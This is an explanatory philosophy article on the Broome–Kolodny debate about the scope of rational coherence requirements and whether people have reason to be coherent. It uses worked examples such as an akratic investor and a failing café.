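# Broome and Kolodny on the normativity of rational coherence

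## What coherence requirements are and why they raise a problem

A person's attitudes are coherent when they fit together. For example, her beliefs are consistent with one another, and she intends to do what she believes she ought to do. Philosophers usually count incoherence as a kind of irrationality, and for a long time most of them took it for granted that people ought to avoid it. Philosophers have questioned this assumption since the late 1990s, largely because of work by John Broome, of the University of Oxford, and Niko Kolodny, of the University of California, Berkeley. The two disagree about how to state the requirements of coherence. They also give different, though not directly opposite, answers to whether anyone has a reason to obey those requirements.

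### Two uses of "ought"

Kolodny begins his 2005 paper *Why Be Rational?* by separating two things people mean when they say that someone ought to have an attitude. They may mean that she has reason to have it, or that she would be irrational not to have it, given her other attitudes. Suppose a man believes that his almanac is never wrong and that it forecasts rain for today. In fact the almanac is worthless and the sky is clear. In the second sense he ought to believe that it will rain, but in the first sense he ought not to, because nothing about the weather favours the belief.

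In this debate, a reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action or an attitude, and it is conclusive when it settles what one ought to do or think. A coherence requirement is a requirement of rationality on how a person's attitudes fit together, whatever the reasons for each of them. Many writers call it a structural requirement and contrast it with "substantive" rationality, which means responding well to one's reasons.

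What a person has reason to do or believe can differ from what rationality requires of her. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, describes a piece of fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a reason not to eat the fish, but a diner with no evidence of it can eat the fish without being irrational. An observer can also recognize that someone is incoherent while knowing nothing about her reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), Benjamin Kiesewetter and Alex Worsnip imagine Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal might fault the first belief and an anarcho-capitalist the second, but they can still agree that Ravi's beliefs clash.

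### Three standard requirements

In its simplest form, the consistency requirement forbids believing both a claim and its negation. A cook breaches a slightly broader version if he believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has just overcooked the eggs. Philosophers disagree about how far to broaden it. An author may believe every claim in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake. Her beliefs are inconsistent, yet several philosophers think she is perfectly rational.

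The means-end requirement links intending an end, believing a means is necessary for it, and intending the means. Brunero, in *Rationality and Normativity*, describes a student who intends to pass his final exams, believes that he must study to pass, and does not intend to study. Kolodny and Brunero explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) that the relevant belief has to be quite specific. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe that she cannot do it without causing pain, and still not intend the pain, because she thinks the tooth will come out whether she intends the pain or not. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to file the final paperwork for her degree, because she can trust herself to form that intention later. Someone is incoherent only if she believes that she will not achieve her end unless she intends the means now,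 and she does not intend it.

The enkratic requirement links believing one ought to do something with intending to do it. Brunero's example of someone who violates it is a man who believes that he ought to get some exercise but does not intend to. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. Broome applies the requirement only to a person who also believes that she will do the thing if and only if she intends to. Someone who believes he ought to be asleep by midnight, and is sure he will fall asleep whether or not he intends to, has no need to intend it. Broome also specifies that the belief must be about what "she herself" ought to do. A club treasurer who has forgotten that she holds the office may believe that the treasurer ought to sign a cheque, yet not be irrational if she does not intend to sign it.

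The rough version is enough for the example used below. Mira's friend owns a failing café. Mira has seen the accounts, which show that it will close within months no matter how much money anyone puts into it. She still believes, wrongly, that she ought to put her savings into the café. She does not intend to do so, although she knows that she will not invest the money unless she intends to.

Mira is therefore akratic. Her akrasia happens to keep her savings safe, which makes her case awkward for anyone who thinks that people ought to be coherent.

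### Wide and narrow scope

Almost everyone agrees that something has gone wrong with Mira's combination of attitudes. Stating the requirement that she violates is harder. Let B stand for "Mira believes that she ought to invest in the café", let I stand for "Mira intends to invest in the café", and let R( ) stand for "rationality requires of Mira that". There are two ways to put these together:

- Narrow scope: B → R(I). If Mira believes that she ought to invest, rationality requires her to intend to invest.
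- Wide scope: R(B → I). Rationality requires of Mira that, if she believes that she ought to invest, she intends to invest.

The two are easy to confuse in ordinary English, but "rationality requires" applies only to the intention in the first and to the whole conditional in the second.

The difference matters because of modus ponens, the rule that allows one to infer Y from "if X, then Y" together with X. Applied to the narrow form, it gives:

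1. B → R(I)
2. B
3. Therefore, R(I)

The argument is valid, and its conclusion is that rationality unconditionally requires Mira to intend to invest. Philosophers call this step detachment because it separates the requirement from its condition.

Now try the same thing with the wide form:

1. R(B → I)
2. B
3. Therefore, R(I)?

This time modus ponens does not apply, because the conditional is only part of the first premise, which says that rationality requires the conditional to hold. The second premise is outside the scope of that requirement.

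We can check that the conclusion does not follow by listing the ways Mira could be coherent on this point. She could have both the belief that she ought to invest and the intention to invest, she could have neither, or she could have the intention without the belief, since people intend many things they regard as optional. Suppose, as a simple model, that rationality requires whatever is true in all three cases. Then it requires the conditional B → I, which is true in all three, but not the intention, which is missing from the second. Adding that Mira actually has the belief does not change this.

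R(I) follows from the wide form only with a further principle, which logicians call factual detachment. Under this principle, if rationality requires that (if X then Y), and X is true, then rationality requires Y. Defenders of wide scope have no reason to accept it, since it would erase the difference between the two forms.

The two forms also differ in how Mira can comply. She can comply with the narrow requirement only by coming to intend to invest. If she gives up her belief instead, the requirement no longer applies to her, but she has not done what it required. She can comply with the wide requirement either by coming to intend to invest or by giving up the belief.

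### Bootstrapping

So far nothing follows about what Mira ought to do, or about what she has reason to do. "Rationality requires" is one thing and "ought" is another. But it is very natural to connect them, and the connection causes trouble for the narrow form:

1. If Mira believes that she ought to invest, rationality requires her to intend to invest.
2. Mira believes that she ought to invest.
3. So rationality requires her to intend to invest.
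4. People ought to do whatever rationality requires of them.
5. So Mira ought to intend to invest.

The conclusion is false. The café's accounts give Mira decisive reason to keep her money, and the only thing on the other side is her own mistaken opinion. The argument implies that holding this opinion makes it correct. Following Michael Bratman's 1987 work on intention, philosophers call this bootstrapping, which means that merely having an attitude creates a reason for it or for acting on it.

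The fourth premise may be too strong. Brunero distinguishes the view that people always have conclusive reason to do what rationality requires from the weaker view that they always have some reason, which other reasons may outweigh. The weaker view is enough to make a requirement normative, in the sense that there is necessarily a reason to do what it requires. It would give Mira only some reason to intend to invest, and friendship may already give her one. But the reason it adds would come only from her error. Brunero raises the same problem with a driver who falsely believes that he ought to speed through a school zone. It is hard to see how that belief could give him any reason to intend to speed.

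In *The Normativity of Rationality*, Way raises a second problem with retreating to the weaker view. People often fail to do something they have some reason to do, and there need be nothing wrong with that. Incoherence, however, looks like a definite failing. If we can say only that there is some reason to avoid it, we have not explained why coherence is a requirement.

The problem extends beyond akrasia. Way applies the same argument to the means-end requirement. He imagines a candidate who intends to get a job and believes that he must assassinate his main rival to get it. Given the narrow form and the link to "ought", the candidate ought to intend the assassination. For consistency, suppose someone believes a proposition out of wishful thinking when the evidence against it is conclusive. The narrow form requires him not to believe its negation, so he ought not to believe what his evidence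 establishes.

### Broome's argument and his remedy

Broome set out the difficulty and his answer to it in a 1999 paper. His sharpest argument is that a belief can't be a reason to believe whatever it entails, because then every belief would justify itself. A philosopher might hold the view he rejects in order to explain why it seems irrational not to believe what obviously follows from one's beliefs. In its narrow form, the view is that if you believe p, and p entails q, then rationality requires you to believe q, and you therefore have a reason to believe q. But every proposition entails itself, so q can be p, and anyone who believes p would then have a reason to believe p. A man who believes on no evidence that his neighbour is a spy would have a reason to believe it simply because he already does.

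The narrow requirement "if you believe p, rationality requires you to believe p" is idle on its own, because it applies only to people who already do what it requires. The absurdity arises when we add the link to reasons, the claim that there must be a reason to comply. Broome's argument therefore shows that the narrow form and the link cannot both be true, but it does not by itself show which is false.

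Broome's (1999) remedy in *Normative requirements* is to distinguish reasons from what he calls normative requirements. He argues that correct reasoning consists in following normative requirements, and that philosophers have mistaken these for reasons. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* (Shackel 2014) explains that a normative requirement implies only a conditional with "ought" on the outside: you ought, if you have the first attitude, to have the second. You may detach an "ought" for the second attitude only if you ought to have the first. Mira ought not to have her belief about the café, so no "ought" detaches. In the case of belief, all that remains is that you ought, if you believe p, to believe p, which nobody can fail to do and which favours no belief over any other.

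Broome treats practical reasoning the same way. He allows that your reasoning may require you to go sailing even if it isn't true that you ought to go.

The wide form blocks the unwelcome inference and also lets Mira's reasons determine how she should become coherent. Even if she ought to be coherent, this means only that she ought either to intend to invest or to stop believing that she should. The accounts give her good reason to stop believing it. The bad conclusion does not follow from the wide form by modus ponens, though critics have since looked for other ways to derive it.

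Thomas Hill, Patricia Greenspan, Jonathan Dancy and Stephen Darwall all read requirements of this kind with wide scope before Broome did, between 1973 and 1983. In an example adapted from Darwall in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. She is irrational if she does not intend to use one, but that gives her no reason to.

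### Two questions

The bootstrapping argument depends on both the narrow form of the requirement and the premise that people ought to do, or at least have some reason to do, what rationality requires. Rejecting either one is enough to block the argument. Whether the requirement is narrow and whether people have reason to comply with it are therefore separate questions, though they are easy to confuse.

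One question is whether coherence requirements all have wide scope or at least some have narrow scope. The other is whether there is always a reason to obey them, whatever their form. An answer to the first does not settle the second. Kolodny holds that some of the requirements are narrow, and he avoids bootstrapping by denying that there is always a reason to comply. On his view, rationality does require Mira to intend to invest, but she has no more reason to invest than she had before. A defender of wide scope can say that people ought to be coherent without implying that Mira ought to part with her savings, but the wide form does not establish that people ought to be coherent. Broome changed his answer to the second question. In his early papers, he took it for granted that people ought to do what rationality requires, but by 2007 he was agnostic about whether they have even a reason to.

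## Whether the requirements have wide or narrow scope

Kolodny's case for narrow scope starts from the question of how a person who is already incoherent can reason her way out of it. He thinks that some kinds of incoherence have only one way out.

### Kolodny's argument from reasoning

In his 2005 paper, Kolodny describes a man who holds two inconsistent beliefs until a bolt of lightning knocks one of them out of his head. The man's beliefs are now coherent, but the change was not rational. Kolodny uses this example to separate state requirements, which only ban a combination of attitudes, from process requirements, which concern how a person forms, keeps or revises her attitudes over time to avoid or escape such a combination. He is interested in process requirements because he thinks that a requirement can guide someone only if it calls for a response, and a ban on a state does not.

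His argument then runs as follows:

1. Some requirements of rationality are process requirements.
2. A process requirement has wide scope only if someone in the conflict can rationally resolve it from either side.
3. Rationally resolving a conflict means reasoning one's way out of it, starting from the attitudes that conflict.
4. So a process requirement has wide scope only if she can reason from each side of the conflict to revising the other.

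Kolodny calls the fourth line the Reasoning Test. By reasoning he means forming, keeping or revising attitudes on the basis of the contents of other attitudes. In *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, Way explains that this reasoning must start from attitudes within the conflict because akrasia is irrational whatever else the person thinks, so we cannot assume she has other attitudes to reason from.

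Mira believes that she ought to invest in the café but does not intend to. She can reason from the belief that she ought to invest to the intention to do so. She cannot reason in the other direction, because the absence of an intention is not an attitude and has no content to reason from. She could come to believe that she does not intend to invest, but that belief would be outside the original conflict, so it does not count for the test. The enkratic requirement therefore fails the test for wide scope. Kolodny concludes that it is narrow, so that if Mira believes she ought to invest, she is required to form the intention. A variant of the test gives the same result for the means-end requirement, which also involves a missing intention.

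Some conflicts are between two attitudes that both have contents, rather than between an attitude and the lack of one. The man who believes on no evidence that his neighbour is a spy might also believe that his evidence doesn't support this. Kolodny's second argument, for such cases, is that reasoning runs only "downstream", from a person's view of the reasons for an attitude to the attitude itself. The man can reason from his low opinion of the evidence to giving up his suspicion, but he can't sensibly reason from "my neighbour is a spy" to "so my evidence must be better than I thought".

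One might object that the man could come to doubt his assessment of the evidence. He might go back over it, find something he had missed, and decide that it was good. Or he might have reliable hunches about people, and take the fact that he can't shake off the suspicion as a sign that it has some basis. Kolodny replies that the man reasons in both cases from something other than the suspicion itself. In the first case he reasons from the evidence he has re-examined, and in the second from a belief about the track record of his hunches, which is more evidence.

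Inconsistent beliefs are harder for Kolodny to handle, since neither belief need be about the reasons for the other. He proposes a disjunction of narrow requirements. The wide form is "rationality requires that you either drop the first belief or drop the second". Kolodny's version is "either rationality requires you to drop the first belief, or rationality requires you to drop the second". The wide form allows the person to drop either belief, whereas Kolodny's requires dropping a particular one, which depends on the person's view of the reasons. If Ravi thinks that his case for the legitimacy of income taxes is weaker than his case against taxes in general, he must give up the belief about income taxes. The disjunction's implications are less clear for someone who has no opinion about which belief is better supported. But Kolodny could concede this case, because his bootstrapping argument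 needs only some narrow requirements, and the enkratic one is enough.

### The 2007 exchange

In his reply, *Wide or narrow scope?* (*Mind*, 2007), Broome objects that narrow requirements can conflict. Suppose Mira's accountant leads her to believe that she ought not to invest, but she also keeps her old belief that she ought to. If the enkratic requirement is narrow, rationality now requires her to intend to invest and also to intend not to. She could satisfy both requirements only by having contradictory intentions, which would itself be irrational. If the requirement is wide, it doesn't require her to have either intention, and she can comply by giving up one of the beliefs.

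Kolodny (2007), in *State or process requirements?*, answered in the same volume that he and Broome had probably been discussing different things. Broome had requirements on states in mind, and he had requirements on processes. If the requirements govern states, Kolodny argues, the debate over scope is sterile. We can check this by going through the four combinations of belief and intention that Mira might have, leaving the accountant aside:

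| Does Mira believe she ought to invest? | Does she intend to invest? | Narrow requirement | Wide requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Yes | No | Violated | Violated |
| No | Yes | Not in force | Satisfied |
| No | No | Not in force | Satisfied |

Mira violates both forms in the second row and neither form in any other row. The forms differ only in the rows where she lacks the belief, because there she satisfies the wide requirement, while the narrow one does not apply to her. Similarly, we could say that someone without a car complies with the rule that drivers must insure their cars, or that the rule doesn't apply to her, but either way she has done nothing wrong.

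The conflicting requirements don't change this. While Mira believes both that she ought to invest and that she ought not to, she can't be coherent, whether the requirements have wide or narrow scope. If she has both intentions, they contradict each other. If she has only one of them, or neither, she is akratic. If she drops one of the beliefs, she can become coherent on either view. The conflict results from her contradictory beliefs, and Kolodny takes Broome's observations to corroborate his own view that scope makes little difference where states are concerned.

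Kolodny takes a different view of process requirements. A process requirement is supposed to direct what Mira does next, and two narrow-scope ones would direct her towards contradictory intentions. Kolodny himself restates Broome's objection in terms of process requirements and suggests a reply. He conjectures that philosophers thought scope was so important because they had been thinking of process requirements without saying so.

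### Full rationality

Broome had used a more formal method to reach a similar result about states. In the same 2007 paper, he supposes that each possible world has a set of propositions that rationality requires of you there. You are fully rational in a world if every proposition in its set is true there. Under the narrow enkratic requirement, "Mira intends to invest" is in the set for every world in which she believes that she ought to invest. Under the wide one, "if Mira believes that she ought to invest, she intends to" is in the set for every world.

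Each form contributes a false proposition only in worlds where she has the belief and lacks the intention, so replacing one form with the other makes no difference to when she is fully rational. Broome infers that we can't settle the question of scope by working out what a fully rational person is like and seeing which form fits her better. He prefers the wide form on other grounds.

Fink (2017), in *The Property of Rationality*, accepts Broome's theorem but thinks it leaves out requirements that depend on what else rationality requires. He proposes one such requirement, Safety: if rationality requires you not to have some attitude, and you believe that an action will give you that attitude, then rationality also requires you not to intend the action.

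His example is a smoker who believes that she ought to give up. She also believes that talking to Simon, a passionate and very persuasive smoker, would instantly convince her that she need not, and she intends to talk to him. On the narrow reading of consistency, because she believes that she ought to give up, rationality requires her not to believe the opposite. By Safety, rationality then requires her not to intend to talk to Simon, so she isn't fully rational. On the wide reading, rationality requires only that she not hold the two beliefs together. It doesn't require her to lack either one in particular, so Safety doesn't apply and she may be fully rational.

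The logic is sound, since a single requirement of this dependent kind is enough to refute Broome's equivalence. It is more doubtful whether Safety is a real requirement of rationality. Fink supports it with a moral analogy: if racist beliefs are gravely immoral, then morality plausibly requires you not to seek out a conversation that you expect to make you a racist. But the moral requirement would still apply to you after the conversation, whereas the smoker's narrow requirement lasts only as long as she believes that she ought to give up. If Simon succeeds, she will presumably stop believing it. Her new belief would then breach no requirement, even on the narrow reading, so it is not obvious why rationality should require her to avoid Simon.

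Fink concludes only that facts about full rationality could help to decide whether the requirements have wide or narrow scope. He does not say that Broome is wrong to favour wide scope.

### The symmetry objection

Someone might accept all this about states and still object to the wide form. Mark Schroeder argues that it fails to distinguish following your conscience from rationalizing. Suppose a man believes that he ought to visit his mother but doesn't intend to. He might form the intention because he believes he ought to go, or he might decide that he can't have been obliged to go because he isn't going anyway. Both changes end his akrasia, and the wide requirement treats them alike, although the second is a recognizable vice. Schroeder sees the same pattern with means and ends. A resolute person takes the means because she is pursuing the end, while an irresolute person gives up the end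 because she isn't going to take the means.

The wide form is meant to be symmetric, however. If Mira rereads the accounts and stops believing that she ought to invest, it is odd to say that she has failed to do something rationality required. Brunero presses this point against the narrow form. It doesn't depend on any link between rationality and reasons, because the narrow form gives the wrong result about what rationality itself requires.

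In his 2013 book *Rationality Through Reasoning*, Broome answers the asymmetry by adding rules about basing, which concern the attitudes a person may hold or drop because of other attitudes. He keeps the enkratic requirement wide, as a requirement on states. He also recognizes a basing prohibition, which says that you must not reject the belief that you ought to do something on the ground that you don't intend to do it. A basing permission says that you may form the intention on the ground that you believe you ought to. The rationalizing son satisfies the enkratic requirement but breaches the prohibition.

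Way defends wide scope along the same lines. He argues that, whether the requirements have wide or narrow scope, we need rules about what attitudes are based on, because a person can believe something out of wishful thinking even when it is rational to believe. These rules explain what is wrong with rationalizing and leave the wide-scope requirement unchanged, since nobody has to claim that complying with it is all there is to being rational.

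Schroeder expected this kind of reply and thought it would turn the wide view back into the narrow one. If a further rule forbids the son to give up his belief, he can obey both rules only by intending to visit, so rationality seems to require him to intend it. But the rule Way proposes only forbids giving up the belief for a bad reason. The son may still give it up for a good one, such as learning that his mother is abroad. Similarly, Mira may give up hers because of the accounts. So no requirement to form the intention follows.

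The basing rules do not make the wide requirement redundant either. Someone may believe on excellent grounds that he ought to exercise, and simply not intend to. None of his attitudes has a bad basis, but he is still akratic, and the wide requirement accounts for that.

### More than coherence?

These rules of Broome's concern more than the fit between a person's attitudes. Two people can have exactly the same beliefs and intentions while only one of them has rationalized. Paul Boghossian, who commented on the book, thinks Broome should go further and accept positive basing requirements, under which an attitude must have a particular basis. Boghossian argues that if you see a cat on a mat and have no reason to distrust your eyes, rationality requires you to base your belief that the cat is there on what you see. Merely having the belief isn't enough, since you might have it for a bad reason.

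Broome (2016), in *Responses*, is not persuaded by the example. Suppose you know that the cat has sat there at this hour every day for years. You are already sure it is there before you look, and when you see it, your belief is still based on what you know of its habits. Broome sees nothing irrational in this. Similarly, he thinks that if you had always intended to do something and only later came to believe that you ought to, you need not start basing your intention on the new belief.

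Broome does concede that rationality plausibly requires you not to have a belief with no basis at all, though he thinks a baseless intention may be fine. He is also willing to accept that perceptual experiences are reasons for belief, and that rationality requires you to believe what such reasons require you to believe. These additions are hard to reconcile with the idea that rationality is only coherence among attitudes, because a baseless belief need not conflict with your other attitudes. But they do not make the enkratic requirement narrow in scope, and Broome does not think they turn state requirements into process requirements. He says rationality requires you not to have contradictory beliefs whether or not you are doing any thinking.

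### Whether the Reasoning Test is sound

The basing rules answer Schroeder, but Kolodny's argument is different. He agrees that complying with a wide requirement would not be enough for rationality, but he claims that a wide process requirement exists only if reasoning can lead out of the conflict in both directions.

Way rejects the premise that a person must be able to resolve the conflict rationally by changing either of the conflicting states. The man who doesn't intend to exercise may know that he ought to, and Kolodny's premise implies that, if the requirement is wide, he must have a rational way to give up something he knows. Way thinks this is too demanding, because an attitude can be perfectly rational even when it is part of an irrational combination, and there may then be no rational way to drop it.

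Kolodny also attacks a demanding version of the wide process requirement. If you believe that you ought to do something and don't intend to, his version requires you either to form the intention on the basis of the belief or to drop the belief on the basis of lacking the intention. Nobody can do the latter by reasoning, so the requirement looks hopeless. Way suggests a simpler one, which requires you either to form the intention or to drop the belief, without specifying a basis. It calls for a response just as much as Kolodny's version does. Kolodny complains that such a requirement would let people escape incoherence in any way they liked, but separate basing rules can limit how they do it. Way's version is also rightly more lenient. A woman who believes that she ought to help a friend may form the intention because the friend is in trouble, and she is no less rational for not having reasoned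 from her belief about what she ought to do.

This seems to be the weakest point in Kolodny's argument. He shows convincingly that people can't reason from the lack of an intention. To establish narrow scope, he also needs to claim that a requirement must match the ways people can reason, and a defender of wide scope who accepts separate basing rules has little reason to agree.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty specific to wide requirements that extend over time. Suppose rationality requires that Mira either not believe on Monday that she ought to invest, or intend on Tuesday to invest. If she has the belief on Monday, by Tuesday she can no longer change that, so she can comply only by forming the intention. The requirement to intend therefore seems to detach, even though the original requirement was wide. Way's formulation avoids this because both of its options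 concern what she does next.

The narrow form also has a problem with timing. People need time to make their attitudes coherent, and we don't usually call them irrational for taking it. But how long they may take depends on their abilities and circumstances, so it is hard to specify a deadline in the requirement. Errol Lord suggests that the intention may be due at any time after the belief, which makes no allowance for the delay.

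### Combining the two forms

Ordinary speech favours the narrow form. People say "if you think you ought to go, you should intend to go", and many philosophers of language reject the idea that such a sentence means that you should make a whole conditional true. Defenders of wide scope seem forced to say either that the sentence has this unlikely meaning or that speakers are constantly mistaken. Worsnip (2015), in *Narrow-scoping for wide-scopers*, argues that they can avoid both. On his view, the fundamental requirements are wide, but the meaning of "should" varies with context, and in the usual contexts the narrow sentence is true because of the wide requirement. Defenders of wide scope can also state the requirement without an "if", as a ban on believing that you ought to do something while not intending to do it.

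Way leaves room for a different compromise, in which some people are required to form the intention. If a person's belief is rational and she has no rational way to give it up, forming the intention is her only reasonable option. Way does not think it implausible that a narrow requirement would apply in such a case. It would apply to the man who knows that he ought to exercise, but not to Mira, because she has seen the accounts and could rationally give up her belief.

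## Whether there is a reason to be coherent

Kolodny attacks the view that you have conclusive reason to do whatever rationality requires of you, which he calls the Reasons Claim. A single exception would refute it. *Why Be Rational?* gives three arguments against the claim, and Kolodny concludes that you need not have even a weaker reason to comply with rationality's requirements.

Broome distinguishes three ways in which rationality might be normative. On the strong version, you always ought to do what rationality requires, because rationality requires it. On the medium version, the requirement is always a reason, but other reasons can outweigh it. If having contradictory beliefs would prevent a war, perhaps you ought to have them, though the requirement would still be a reason not to. On the weak version, whenever rationality requires something, there is some reason to do it, but that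 reason need not be the requirement itself. The strong and medium versions both entail the weak one, so an argument against the weak version is an argument against all three.

### Bootstrapping again

Kolodny's first argument combines the bootstrapping problem with his case for narrow scope. If the enkratic requirement has narrow scope, the Reasons Claim implies that Mira has conclusive reason to intend to invest in the café, whatever the accounts show.

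Weakening "conclusive reason" to "some reason" does not remove the problem. Another investor might have exactly balanced reasons for and against investing. If believing that she ought to invest gave her even a slight reason to intend to, she would have most reason to intend to invest simply because she believed she ought to.

The best reply is to deny that any of the requirements are narrow, so that Mira has conclusive reason only to do one of two things: give up her belief or form the intention. But reasons usually carry over from a goal to the ways of achieving it. Someone with a reason to be in England, for example, has a reason to catch a plane there. Joseph Raz and Kieran Setiya have each used a principle of this kind, called a transmission principle, to argue that wide scope leads back to bootstrapping.

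### Whether wide scope avoids the problem

Raz (2005) discusses means and ends in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*. Suppose you have a reason either to take the means to an end or to give up the end. You conform to that reason by doing either one. Raz infers that you have a reason to do each, though not to do both, since doing one makes the other unnecessary. So anyone who intends an end has a reason to take the means to it, however worthless the end is. By the same reasoning, Mira has a reason to intend to invest.

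Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, replies with a counterexample to show that a reason to do one of two things need not be a reason to do each of them. You have good reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. Eating the lunch in front of you would prevent the hunger, and so would killing yourself, but it doesn't follow that you have any reason to kill yourself. If you have even a slight reason to stay alive, the fact that death would prevent hunger does nothing to offset it.

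Broome takes Raz's argument to rely on his facilitative principle, which concerns reasons to do whatever helps us do something worthwhile. However, Raz says in a footnote that his argument needs only the simpler point that doing one of two things makes it true that you have done one or the other. The lunch example also counts against this version of the argument, since killing yourself makes it true that you have either eaten lunch or killed yourself.

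Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, points out that Raz's kind of inference would create a great many reasons. You can't put all your green books on the roof without taking them off the shelf. If there is always a reason either to intend the means or not to intend the end, then you have a reason to intend to take the books down, even if you have no interest in putting them on the roof. Mark Schroeder has suggested that such claims may sound false only because very weak reasons are not worth mentioning. That might make the result easier to accept, but Way sees nothing in the relation between taking the books down and putting them on the roof that could give you that reason.

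Setiya's argument is harder to answer because it concerns necessary means. Way presents it with a smoker who cannot give up his intention to smoke. To apply it to Mira, suppose that she is psychologically unable to give up her belief about the café:

1. Mira has conclusive reason either to give up her belief or to intend to invest.
2. She cannot give up her belief, so she can do one or the other only by intending to invest.
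3. If you have a reason to do something, you have at least as strong a reason to do whatever is necessary for it.
4. So Mira has conclusive reason to intend to invest.

The requirement in the first line has wide scope, but the conclusion is still the one that wide scope was meant to avoid. Claiming only that there is "some reason" doesn't help either.

Broome rejects the third premise. Suppose you ought to see a doctor and can't do so without taking the day off work, but if you took the day off, you would spend it watching television and not see the doctor. Broome concludes that you ought not to take the day off. In a similar example of his, perhaps you ought to buy a can of paint and decorate your kitchen, but if you aren't going to decorate it, buying the paint may be pointless.

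In both examples, something else must happen before the first step does any good. Way therefore restricts the principle to means that are both necessary and sufficient. Taking the day off isn't sufficient for seeing the doctor, so the restricted principle doesn't cover that example. But if Mira can't give up her belief, forming the intention is both necessary and sufficient for complying with the wide requirement, so Setiya's argument still works.

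Benjamin Kiesewetter defends the principle for necessary means without this restriction. He thinks Broome's kind of counterexample depends on actualism, the view that whether you ought to take a step depends on what you would in fact do afterwards, and he rejects actualism. On his view, you ought to take the day off even if you would waste it, because you can take the day off and see the doctor, and you ought to do both. He gives up the coherence requirements rather than the claim that rationality is normative.

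Raz's argument fails, since the lunch example shows that a reason to do something does not transmit to every way of doing it. Setiya's argument is a serious problem for anyone who says there is always conclusive reason to be coherent. To resist it, a defender of wide scope needs to explain why reasons for coherence do not transmit in the usual way.

### The search for a reason

Kolodny's second argument is that nobody can say what the reason to be coherent is. If there is always such a reason, some fact must provide it in every case, including cases like Mira's. He considers several candidates and finds that none provides a reason in every case.

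We might have a reason to be coherent because coherence is useful. But complying with a requirement does not always lead to anything worthwhile, and Mira would lose her savings if she formed the intention. It is more plausible that a general disposition to be coherent is useful over a lifetime. This gives us a reason to have the disposition, but not a reason to act on it each time. Rule utilitarians face a similar problem. They hold that we should follow the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good, so they have to explain why we should follow such a rule even when breaking it would do more good.

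Broome explores the same idea at length and with some sympathy. He grants that we ought to have what he calls the rational faculty, the set of abilities and dispositions that causes us to satisfy many of the requirements, and he thinks this is because of what it helps us achieve. He imagines "quirky" worlds in which people who believe whatever comes into their heads do better than rational people, and finds it plausible that nobody there ought to have the faculty.

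But it does not follow that we have a reason to satisfy each requirement. If you ought to take a drug for a serious disease, and it makes you unsteady on your feet, that doesn't give you a reason to be unsteady. Broome then asks whether we ought to be *fully* rational, since anyone who is fully rational necessarily satisfies every requirement. He finds no instrumental argument for this. Nobody can be fully rational, and even if someone could, she would achieve more by occasionally breaking a requirement, as Mira does.

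Another possible reason to be coherent is that agency requires it. A creature whose attitudes never fitted together would arguably not have beliefs and intentions. But agency cannot require perfect coherence, because people are sometimes incoherent. If it requires only a general tendency towards coherence, a single lapse does not threaten it.

The remaining candidate is that coherence is worth having for its own sake. Kolodny finds it "outlandish" to rank this kind of "psychic tidiness" with pleasure, friendship and knowledge. Way adds that even if coherence has some such value, it is hard to see how that value could be important enough to explain why the requirements are so strict.

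Michael Bratman proposes a reason to be coherent that isn't on Kolodny's list. In *Rational Planning Agency*, he accepts that there are pragmatic reasons to be someone who makes plans, but thinks they do not fully explain why the norms of planning have force in a particular case. He therefore appeals to self-governance. You can govern your own life only if there is a fact about where you stand, and Bratman argues that there is no such fact if your intentions are incoherent. Brunero, in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, gives the example of his son, who intends to go on a bike ride and believes he will go only if he does his chores, but doesn't intend to do them. On Bratman's view, there is no fact about where the boy stands on the bike ride, and his reason to govern his own life gives him a reason to resolve the incoherence.

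Brunero objects that Bratman's account gives us too few reasons in some cases and too many in others. It gives too few because someone can be incoherent and still have a place where they stand, for example if they are wholeheartedly committed to an end but, out of laziness, don't intend the means. It gives too many because ambivalent people also lack a place where they stand. Brunero describes Sally, who is torn between a career in philosophy, which she would find fulfilling, and a job in Silicon Valley, which would let her give much more to charity. Her mixed feelings seem reasonable, since she has good reasons on both sides, but Bratman's account implies that she has a weighty reason to get rid of them. Harry Frankfurt, from whom Bratman takes the idea of where a person stands, would accept this implication, because he regards ambivalence as a disease of the will that makes it impossible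 to achieve anything. Brunero replies that Sally could choose philosophy and succeed at it while remaining ambivalent.

Bratman's own conclusion is also weaker than the Reasons Claim. In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, he argues that there is "normally" a reason of self-governance to conform to the norms. This lets him answer Setiya that the reason need not apply to someone who can't give up an end, because she is not in a position to govern herself with respect to it. But then there is not always a reason to comply. The account also covers only intentions, so it does not explain why anyone should avoid inconsistent beliefs.

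In a 2008 article, Nicholas Southwood argues that the requirements of rationality are normative in their own right, because they are demands of a person's own standpoint. He thinks that asking what reason we have to obey them wrongly assumes that their authority must come from somewhere else. On this view, Mira's incoherence is a failure to honour her own judgment, even though that judgment is wrong. This avoids Kolodny's second argument, but it does so by using "normative" in a different sense. Southwood can agree with Kolodny that Mira may have no reason to be coherent, but he denies that the requirements therefore lack authority over her.

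### Reasoning from the requirement

Kolodny's third argument is that we do not form attitudes on the basis that rationality requires them, and that in the case of belief we cannot. If "rationality requires it" were a reason for an attitude, we should be able to form the attitude on that basis.

The argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of reasons for attitudes. An object-given reason depends on what the attitude is about. Evidence that it will rain, for example, is an object-given reason to believe that it will. A state-given reason depends on features of the attitude itself, usually the benefits of having it. The standard example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars to intend to drink a toxin that would make you ill, and you will get the money whether or not you drink it. The money is a state-given reason to form the intention, while the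 illness is an object-given reason against it.

People can't usually form a belief in response to a state-given reason. If someone offers you money to believe that it will rain, you may want to believe it and try to make yourself do so, but you can't conclude from the offer that it will rain. Many philosophers infer that the offer is not a reason to believe it. Likewise, the fact that a belief would make you coherent is not evidence that the belief is true. Suppose you think it has started to rain, and you also think that rain would melt the snow outside. You work out that the snow will melt by thinking about the rain and the snow, without considering whether rationality requires you to believe it.

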